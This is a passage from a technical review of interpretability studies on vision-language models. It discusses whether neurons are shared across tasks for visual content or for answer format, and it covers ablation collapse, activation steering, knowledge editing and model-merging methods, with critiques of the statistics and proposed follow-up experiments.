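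A third possibility is that neurons are shared because they help the model check a statement against a picture, whatever the statement is about and whatever words the model uses to answer. "Is there a cat?" and "Does this caption describe the image?" both require this check.

### Painting over the text

The best evidence that neurons are shared for content comes from captioning, where covering the text in the photographs changed which shared group of neurons mattered most. Wang and colleagues covered the text with a neutral colour, using locations that people had marked, then asked for captions again with the same instruction and the same groups of neurons.

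| Model | Group of neurons | Drop in captioning with visible text (%) | Drop with covered text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Question answering, reading and captioning | 14.30 | 4.37 |
| LLaVA | Question answering and captioning | 5.00 | 11.00 |
| Qwen | Question answering, reading and captioning | 16.12 | 7.68 |
| Qwen | Question answering and captioning | 6.10 | 13.25 |

The model still had to write one sentence, so a general need to produce sentences can't explain why the groups switched order. The three-task group seems to matter largely because of the lettering. Some of the group's effect remains, perhaps because it has other functions or because the annotators missed some of the lettering.

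However, covering the text can also change the words in the caption. If a model can no longer see the name on a shop, it will probably leave the name out. Neurons that help write the name would then matter less, just like neurons that help recognise it. The test therefore separates the content of a picture from the general form of the answer, but not from its particular words.

The larger effect of the two-task group is harder to interpret. The model may rely more on objects when it can't read the text, or the patches may have made captioning harder in general. The researchers report only percentage drops, not the captioning scores for the covered photographs before masking. Covering text-free areas of the same size would show whether hiding the text caused the larger effect.

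The test also doesn't address the Yes/No hypothesis, because it changes the pictures and not the answer format, and it covers only captioning.

### Which words the groups promote

Wang and colleagues also used a method called the logit lens to examine which words each group of neurons promotes. At each layer, they compared the feed-forward network's output with the stored vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, both with the group active and with it masked. They looked for the five tokens that lost the most support when the group was masked, using one example per task in LLaVA.

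| Task | Task-specific neurons promote | Most damaging shared group promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | General categories of answer | Specific words that fit the picture |
| Reading text | "transcribe", "text", "inside", "reads" | Pieces of "SANS", part of the lettering |
| Captioning | "main", "central", "The", "A", "In" | "boats", "dock", "lake" |
| Retrieval | "Yes", "True", "Match" | "trains", "tracks", "rural" |

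In these examples, shared neurons promote content, while task-specific neurons mostly promote words related to the format or the instruction. The retrieval example is direct evidence against the Yes/No hypothesis, because masking the retrieval-only neurons reduces support for "Yes", while masking the neurons shared with question answering mainly affects words for things in the picture.

But these are single examples, and a list of five tokens can leave out a lot. The shared group might also promote "Yes", but less strongly than "trains". It might promote "Yes" more strongly on a different example, particularly if most of its overlap with question answering comes from yes/no questions.

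Some of the words could also come from the prompt. The reading instruction contains "transcribe", "text" and "inside", so the reading-only neurons may promote these words because they appear in the instruction. The retrieval prompt contains a candidate caption, and if that caption mentions trains, neurons could promote "trains" without using the picture. Repeating the analysis with a caption about something else would show whether the word comes from the picture or the prompt.

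### The same judgement in two formats

Text-only tasks provide stronger evidence that answer format matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model can give conflicting judgements when only the form of the answer changes. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

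The researchers tested the models on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is and how positive a review is. For each task, they found one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for answers in words, usually "Yes" or "No". They call the part shared by both circuits the latent evaluator and the remaining parts task formatters.

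In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three attention heads were common to both formats, nine were specific to ratings and five were specific to yes/no answers. In the middle layers, the rating and yes/no versions of the similarity task overlapped about as much as similarity ratings did with ratings on other tasks. In the final layers, the two versions overlapped less than ratings on different tasks did. In those layers, a shared answer format therefore seems to produce more overlap than a shared judgement about the same sentences.

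Some of this difference may come from the prompts, which end in "Rating:" for one format and usually "Answer:" for the other. When Feldhus and colleagues renamed labels in the rating prompts and rephrased the question, overlap with the original circuit fell by 10 to 25 percentage points more than when they only reworded the instruction.

They also tested whether the common part represents the judgement itself. They recorded its activations on an example that the model rated highly, then inserted them when the model was about to answer "No", or something else negative, to a different example. In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned at least 99% of the answers positive on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. The model always answered in the words of the new format and never produced a "5". This is good evidence that this model represents the judgement independently of the answer format.

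The results were much weaker elsewhere. Gemma-3-27B changed 97% of its answers on sentence similarity but at most about 5% on any other task, and Llama-3.1-8B never changed more than 25%. Feldhus and colleagues think the later, format-specific parts often fail to use the inserted judgement. They acknowledge that in those cases the supposedly common activations might also depend on the format.

Another of their experiments gives some support to that alternative. They calculated the average difference in activations between high and low judgements on one task, then added it to the activations on another. Adding the difference from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for whether one statement follows from another from 2.75 to 4.94. But adding the difference from yes/no answers about sentence similarity lowered its average similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08. In the other four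 models, the same transfer from yes/no answers changed the average rating by between −0.66 and +0.43. The transfer between rating tasks may therefore be partly due to a tendency to choose high numbers.

These circuits consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so they don't show whether single neurons specialise in an answer format. But if the same pattern holds for tasks with images, retrieval and yes/no questions should share some late neurons even when they are about different things. HONES may be especially sensitive to this because it scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where Nikankin and colleagues found the highest overlap between picture and text versions of a task.

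### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the Yes/No hypothesis by masking the group of neurons shared by question answering and retrieval, then measuring question-answering accuracy separately on yes/no questions and on all other questions.

Suppose 41% of the questions are yes/no questions, and the intact LLaVA gets 80% of those and 55% of the others right. Its overall accuracy would then be about 65%, which matches its actual accuracy. Masking the group lowers overall accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but the two explanations predict different patterns across the two types of question.

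| Reason the neurons matter | Accuracy on yes/no questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the content of the picture | 80% → 73% | 55% → 48% |
| Only the words "Yes" and "No" | 80% → 63% | 55% → 55% |

Even if neurons are shared for content, the drop could be somewhat smaller for yes/no questions, because a model that misses the relevant part of the picture can still guess many of those answers correctly.

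In existing results, masking the same group of neurons lowers Qwen's overall accuracy by about 17.6 points, and answer words alone seem unlikely to explain this drop. If the whole drop came from yes/no questions, and these made up an estimated 41% of the test, accuracy on them would have to fall by 43 points. A model that started at 85% would end at 42%, probably worse than if it always answered "no". A fall that large is still possible if masking stops the model from giving yes/no answers. The required fall would also be only 29 points if yes/no questions made up 60% of the test.

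Even if the damage is limited to yes/no questions, the neurons might be shared because they check statements rather than because they produce "Yes". Researchers could test this by changing the retrieval prompt so that the model answers "A" for a correct caption and "B" for an incorrect one. If the group matters because it promotes "Yes", masking it should do much less damage with the new prompt. If it helps to check the caption or recognise what is in the picture, the damage should be similar. The comparison is fair only if the intact model does about equally well with both prompts.

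Researchers should also rank the retrieval neurons again using the new prompt. If their overlap with the question-answering neurons fell sharply, that would show that the answer words had helped create the shared group.

VQAv2 allows another check because Goyal and colleagues paired most questions with two similar photographs that have different answers. For a yes/no question, the right answer is usually "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. If masking only weakened the model's tendency to say "yes", it would answer "no" more often for both photographs. If masking removed information about the picture, we would expect both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers. About 9% of the new photographs had the same answer as the original, so researchers would have to leave those pairs out.

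The group may also contain both neurons shared for content and neurons shared for answer format. Researchers could divide it by how strongly each neuron promotes "Yes" on the retrieval prompts and mask the two halves separately. If masking the half that promotes "Yes" less still lowered accuracy on questions about colours and objects, those neurons would be better candidates for shared visual understanding.

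## What overlap implies for ablating, editing and merging

Changing a neuron that two tasks share can affect both, whether they share it for content or for answer format. Researchers who want to improve a model therefore have to decide whether shared neurons are good or risky targets. They usually rely on ablation for this, but a large drop in performance after ablation can also mean that the whole model has stopped working.

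### When ablation breaks the whole model

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, masking five neurons was enough to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B from producing meaningful text. The researchers gave the model 300 photographs of each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, cups and trains, and asked it to describe the object. They scored each neuron by combining its activation with the gradient of the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of its error:

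$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{i,n}}\right|^{\alpha}|z_{i,n}|$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs, and $\alpha$ controls how much the gradient affects the score. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 for a second model, InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, and to 0 for LLaVA, so LLaVA's score is the mean activation.

They then masked more and more of the top-ranked neurons and tested the model on 100 new photographs of each object. They measured how well its descriptions matched the pictures (the CLIP score) and how uncertain it was about each token (perplexity). A perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens. They counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and its CLIP score was 22 or lower, about the level of a random description.

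| Part of the model | Units masked in LLaVA | Units masked in InstructBLIP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons in the decoder | 5 | 1,200 to 10,600 | Collapse |
| Output positions of the decoder's feed-forward layers | 4 | 1,000 to 14,400 | Collapse |
| Adapter | 2,500 to 4,000 | 30 to 150 | Descriptions don't match the pictures |
| Image encoder | 17,500 to 30,000 | 20,000 to 62,500 | Descriptions don't match the pictures |

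Masking five neurons raised LLaVA's perplexity from about 2 or 3 to more than 7,000. The same five neurons caused the collapse for every kind of object. Three are in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. Masking five random neurons had a negligible effect.

The researchers emphasise an even smaller number, four, but this counts masked output positions, not neurons. Each feed-forward layer adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, and masking one position in that vector removes what all 11,008 neurons in the layer add there.

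They also describe InstructBLIP's 1,200 neurons as less than a millionth of the model's parameters, but this compares a count of neurons with a count of weights. The 1,200 are about 0.3% of the decoder's feed-forward neurons. For pictures of trains, the collapse took 3% of the neurons, more than the 1% that Wang and colleagues mask for each task.

### Telling a lost skill from a breakdown

Three checks can help distinguish neurons that matter for one task from neurons that the model needs to function at all.

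| Check | If the neurons matter for one task | If the whole model has broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Test other tasks, including text-only ones | Most scores change little | Nearly all scores fall |
| Read the model's answers | Fluent but wrong | Empty, repetitive or meaningless |
| Replace activations with their average instead of zero | Much of the damage remains | The damage may largely disappear |

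LLaVA failed the first two checks. It collapsed on text-only prompts as well, and its answers were empty or repetitive.

Perplexity alone isn't a reliable check on fluency. Before the collapse, LLaVA's perplexity stayed stable even though its answers already contained meaningless strings. Its CLIP score for pictures of cars fell from 31 to 21 at this stage, which could be mistaken for a failure to understand the picture.

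The researchers didn't try replacing each of the five neurons' activations with its average. The five neurons were the same for every object, so their activations may be nearly constant. If they are, the model should keep working after this replacement.

HONES is unlikely to select such neurons because it ignores contributions that don't depend on a task's important attention heads. LLaVA still scored 0.86 on retrieval with its top 1% of retrieval neurons masked, so it had not collapsed. The scores of zero that Cui and colleagues found after deactivating shared units look more like a general breakdown.

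Wang and colleagues also ranked LLaVA's neurons by mean activation, but masking the top 1% lowered question-answering performance by only 6.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse, because we would expect these 3,500 neurons to include the five that caused it. The two studies measured activations at different tokens, which may have changed the ranking. They may also have masked the neurons differently.

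Masking most of the shared groups found with HONES doesn't seem to cause a general breakdown, because it has only a small effect on at least one of the tasks that share them. The evidence is weaker for the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval, because they matter for both tasks and no results are reported for reading or captioning. For each model, 16 of the 44 possible results (11 shared groups on four tasks) are missing.

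### Steering shared neurons

Steering is a gentler intervention than ablation. Wang and colleagues multiplied the activation of each chosen neuron by its own scale, $\tilde{z}_i = \lambda_i z_i$, and left the model's weights unchanged. They learned the scales on the 2,000 tuning photographs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_\lambda\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on task $t$, and $p$ and $p_\lambda$ are the original and steered models' probabilities for the next token. The KL term penalises differences between the two, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

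For each task, they steered a fixed number of neurons from the shared group that had caused the most damage when masked. The table gives the average score over the four tasks.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.5723 | 0.6259 |
| Learned scales for random neurons | 0.5718 | 0.6253 |
| Doubling the shared neurons' activations | 0.5773 | 0.6291 |
| Learned scales for shared neurons, no penalty | 0.5780 | 0.6281 |
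| One tuned scale for all the shared neurons | 0.5870 | 0.6311 |
| Learned scales for shared neurons, with penalty | 0.5946 | 0.6403 |

Steering improved every task in both models. In LLaVA, question answering rose from 0.652 to 0.673 and captioning from 0.129 to 0.141. Steering random neurons gave no gain, so the choice of neurons matters. Removing the penalty eliminated about three quarters of LLaVA's average gain and 85% of Qwen's, possibly because the scales then fit the 2,000 tuning photographs too closely.

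The gains are probably real, but the reported p-values look too low. Wang and colleagues report values below 0.001 for every task in LLaVA. But on their samples of 500 photographs, the average gain in captioning was 1.22 points, not much more than its standard deviation of 0.90. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the test they describe should give a p-value of about 0.17. The same gain would be convincing on all 3,000 test photographs, because random variation should be much smaller.

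Steering also gives some evidence that the shared groups matter for pictures outside COCO. With the scales learned on COCO, the average score on GQA, TextVQA and Flickr30k rose from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen. When the researchers relearned the scales on 20% of the new data, the averages on the rest rose to 0.526 and 0.579. Steering random neurons again gave no gain.

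None of this shows that shared neurons are better targets than task-specific ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether steering a task-specific group of the same size would give similar gains. They also chose the shared groups based on how much damage masking them caused, so any advantage could come from the neurons' importance to the task rather than from being shared.

In Qwen, masking another task's neurons sometimes helped more than steering. Masking the reading-only neurons improved question answering by 3.4%, compared with 2.3% for steering. Masking the caption-only neurons improved reading by 3.8%, compared with 3.2% for steering. These are the best results from several neuron groups on the test photographs, so chance may have inflated them. They still suggest that some neurons worth targeting are not among a task's own top neurons.

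The effects of steering for one task on the others are also unknown. Each task has its own scales, so the average of 0.5946 combines four differently steered versions of LLaVA, and the researchers report each version's score only on its own task. The penalty doesn't directly limit changes on the other tasks, because it compares the two models only on examples of the task being steered. These side effects may not matter if users can switch scales whenever they change tasks, but a single set of scales for all four tasks would need to be tested on all of them.

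### Editing a fact for pictures and for text

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a model, such as the club a footballer plays for, while keeping other answers the same. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an edit can work when the question comes with a picture but fail when the same question is in text alone. They suspected that the model uses different neurons in the two cases.

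To find those neurons, they asked about the same fact in three ways:

- a text-only prompt that names the person or object
- an image prompt that shows a picture and refers to something like "the person in the image"
- a paired prompt that shows the picture and also gives the name

Neurons were scored by their projection onto output tokens, and the top 50, 100 or 1,000 were kept for each kind of prompt. In InstructBLIP, the text and image sets overlapped by only about 2%, while the image and paired sets overlapped by about 93%. The text and image sets also overlapped little in LLaVA, but by about 30% in Qwen-VL.

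Fu and colleagues conclude that these models store knowledge in separate pathways for text and images. But an overlap of 2% is well above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 neurons would have an IoU of about 0.1%. Adding a picture could also change which neurons rank highest, regardless of where the fact is stored. Researchers could test this by adding an unrelated picture to the text-only prompt. If the top neurons then resembled the image set, the low overlap would be weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

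Their editing method, DECODE, adds a learned vector $\delta_i$ to a neuron's output vector:

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \delta_i$$

DECODE trains its edits in two separate stages, using text-only prompts for the text neurons and image prompts for the image neurons. Its objective rewards the new answer and includes a penalty meant to preserve other knowledge.

The table compares DECODE with ordinary fine-tuning and FiNE, an earlier method that also edits selected neurons. Success is the percentage of edited questions that the model answers with the new fact. Locality measures how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions are before and after the edit, with 100 meaning no change.

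| Model | Method | Success, text only | Success, with picture | Locality, text only | Locality, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| InstructBLIP | DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 46.1 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 | 28.0 | 34.1 |
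| LLaVA | DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 | 18.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-VL | DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 | 68.5 | 93.9 |

Fine-tuning changes the fact most successfully, but it also changes unrelated answers the most. DECODE usually preserves them better, although its locality of around 50 in two of the models is still a large side effect. SERAC, which stores edits outside the model and decides when to use them, keeps locality close to 100, but its text-only success is below 30%.

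The size of the overlap doesn't reliably predict whether an edit will transfer from pictures to text. With FiNE, success is lower on text alone than with a picture, by 18 points in InstructBLIP and 12 points in Qwen-VL, as we might expect from their overlaps. But in LLaVA, where overlap is also low, the difference is only 4 points.

The first stage of DECODE provides a more direct test, because it edits only one set of neurons.

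| Model | Neurons edited | Success, text only | Success, with picture | Locality, text only | Locality, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text neurons | 88.7 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Image neurons | 86.7 | 84.0 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA | Text neurons | 65.9 | 25.8 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| LLaVA | Image neurons | 63.9 | 88.5 | 46.7 | 51.4 |

In InstructBLIP, the image and text neurons barely overlap, but editing the image neurons changed the text-only answer almost as often as editing the text neurons did. The pathways are therefore less separate than the low overlap suggests. One possible reason is that a neuron outside the top 1,000 for text can still be active on text-only prompts, so changing its output vector affects those prompts too.

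In LLaVA, editing the image neurons after the text neurons raised editing success with a picture from 25.8% to 91.1%, but locality fell from about 72 to 55. Fu and colleagues also edited both sets together, which worked better on average than editing only the neurons found with paired prompts, but locality was worse.

The order of the stages also matters, though it isn't clear why. Editing InstructBLIP's text neurons first and its image neurons second gave almost the same final scores as editing the image neurons alone, possibly because the second stage overwrote the first.

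### Merging models at shared units

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same structure. Cui and colleagues used it to transfer mathematical ability from a text-only model to a vision-language model through the units that both use for multi-step problems. They call the method Shared Neuron Low-Rank Fusion. For each weight matrix, they first calculate the difference between the text model and the vision-language model:

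$$\Delta = W_{\text{text}} - W_{\text{VL}}$$

They then simplify $\Delta$ to $\Delta^{(r)}$, which keeps only its $r$ strongest patterns, and add part of the result to the vision-language model:

$$\widetilde{W} = W_{\text{VL}} + \beta\, M_S\left(\Delta^{(r)}\right)$$

$M_S$ sets every entry outside the shared units to zero, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the shared units' weights move a fifth of the way towards the simplified text model, and all other weights stay the same.

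| Vision-language model | MathVista, step-by-step answers | ScienceQA | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.6 → 55.2 | 52.5 → 75.1 | 0.018 → 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 → 53.3 | 54.5 → 55.4 | 0.116 → 0.179 |
| Intern2.5-VL-4B | 60.4 → 60.6 | 97.4 → 97.3 | 0.000 → 0.186 |
| Idefics3-8B | 50.1 → 50.4 | 25.9 → 40.5 | 0.084 → 0.097 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 35.8 → 36.5 | 74.4 → 74.6 | 0.051 → 0.051 |

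Only the two Qwen models show clear gains in mathematics. Some of the largest gains on other tests start from suspiciously low scores. Before merging, Intern2.5-VL-4B scored zero on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of a university-level multiple-choice test, which suggests that the scoring didn't recognise its answers. If so, merging may have changed how the model wrote its answers rather than how well it reasoned.

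Side effects on the perception tests were small. Scores on MME rose in all five models, and scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, changed by at most 1.1 points. So even if ablating units by setting their weights to zero does large damage, that doesn't necessarily mean that moving the same weights slightly towards another model's will be harmful.

However, the main experiments don't show that the merge works because the units are shared. Cui and colleagues tried three other ways of merging the shared units, and some did as well or better on individual tests. For example, simple linear merging raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on one version of MathVista from 37.5 to 44.1, compared with 42.1 for low-rank fusion. These comparisons change the merging formula but keep the same units. Merging an equal number of random or unshared units would show whether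 sharing matters.

Cui and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for changing only the shared units. If changes to other units sharply increase the loss, a merge that avoids those changes should do better for a small $\beta$. But they assume that any benefit from changing the other units is small, and the missing comparison would test that assumption.

### Restoring and protecting language ability

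Training a language model to use images can damage its ability to handle text. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, tried to repair this damage after training by restoring part of the original language model. They selected neurons by how much training had changed them instead of by overlap:

$$C(i)=\sum_j |\Delta_{i,j}|$$

Here $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change in weight $j$ of neuron $i$. They count units in both attention and feed-forward layers as neurons. They assumed that the few neurons with large changes had acquired visual skills, while small changes spread across the rest had harmed language ability. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, therefore keeps the large changes and reduces the others.

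| Version of the decoder | Llama3: language | Llama3: visual | Mistral: language | Mistral: visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on images | 57.1 | 64.8 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| Original language model | 62.9 | 48.6 | 56.9 | 32.5 |
| Task Arithmetic (all changes scaled down) | 61.4 | 63.9 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Task Arithmetic with the most-changed neurons restored | 61.9 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 62.7 |

Both merges recovered much of Llama3's language ability with little loss of visual ability. But restoring the most-changed neurons raised each model's average of language and visual scores by only about 0.25 points over Task Arithmetic alone. Selecting particular neurons therefore mattered much less than scaling down the changes.

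In another test on Llama3, the researchers removed most of the small changes and then restored a growing number of the most-changed neurons. Language ability fell gradually, while visual ability rose sharply at first and then declined. Beyond that peak, restoring more neurons could harm both abilities.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, instead tried to prevent the damage during training. They scored each neuron on text-only examples and again on examples with images, by multiplying the typical size of its activation by the length of its output vector. In each layer, they selected the smallest set of neurons that accounted for 80% of the total score for each kind of input. They then treated four groups differently:

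- neurons selected only for text stay frozen
- neurons selected only for images train normally
- neurons selected for both train with a penalty on large changes
- neurons selected for neither train normally

These shared neurons are shared across kinds of input, not necessarily across tasks. For each one, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\left\lVert W_{\text{in}}-W_{\text{in}}^{0}\right\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{out}}\left(1-\cos(w,w^{0})\right)$$

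where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w$ are the neuron's input weights and output vector, a superscript 0 marks their values before training, and both $\lambda$ values are 0.1. The second term lets the output vector change length but discourages it from changing direction. If $w$ goes from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$, the term is zero. If it goes to $(4, 3)$, the cosine is 0.96 and the term is 0.004.

The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B on 11 language tests and five tests with images.

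| Method | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 48.99 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary training on images | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | 45.82 | 58.07 |
| EWC (penalises changes to weights important for earlier learning) | 46.27 | 57.51 |
| WINGS (changes the model's architecture) | 46.22 | 62.17 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |

NeuPAT restored the average language score without lowering the average image score. However, it scored 56.4 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 64.6 for the original model. A 6-point gain on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, helped offset this drop in the average.

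These results support treating different groups of neurons differently. But NeuPAT changes the treatment of several groups at once, so comparing it with ordinary training doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from protecting shared neurons. Freezing the text neurons could account for much of it.

### Larger effects and wider side effects

Someone who wants to improve captions could target caption-only neurons or the neurons shared by captioning, question answering and reading. The table compares the two groups using Wang and colleagues' ablation results, which give a rough idea of what the choice involves.

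| Model | Neurons masked | Captioning drop (%) | Question-answering drop (%) | Reading drop (%) | Retrieval drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Caption-only | 6.20 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −0.20 |
| LLaVA | Shared by the three tasks | 14.30 | 1.40 | 3.10 | Not reported |
| Qwen | Caption-only | 7.35 | 2.35 | −3.80 | 0.10 |
| Qwen | Shared by the three tasks | 16.12 | 4.80 | 3.80 | Not reported |

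The shared neurons affect captioning more than twice as much as the caption-only neurons do in both models, but they also affect question answering and reading more. They could be the better target for someone who needs a large change in captions and can accept some change in the other tasks. The caption-only neurons look safer if the other tasks have to stay the same.

The effect of masking a neuron doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering it. Masking removes the neuron's whole contribution, while steering might raise or lower that contribution by 10%. The effects of separate groups of neurons also aren't additive, so researchers can't predict the result of adjusting two groups together by testing each group alone.

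Part of the difference may come from the strength of the intervention rather than from sharing. If doubling the activations of the caption-only neurons improved captions as much as a 20% increase in the shared neurons, it could have equally wide side effects. A fair comparison would match the two sets for size and rank, adjust each until captions improved by the same amount, and then measure the damage to other tasks. Those tasks should include text-only ones, because one-word answers about a photograph might not reveal a general loss of fluency.
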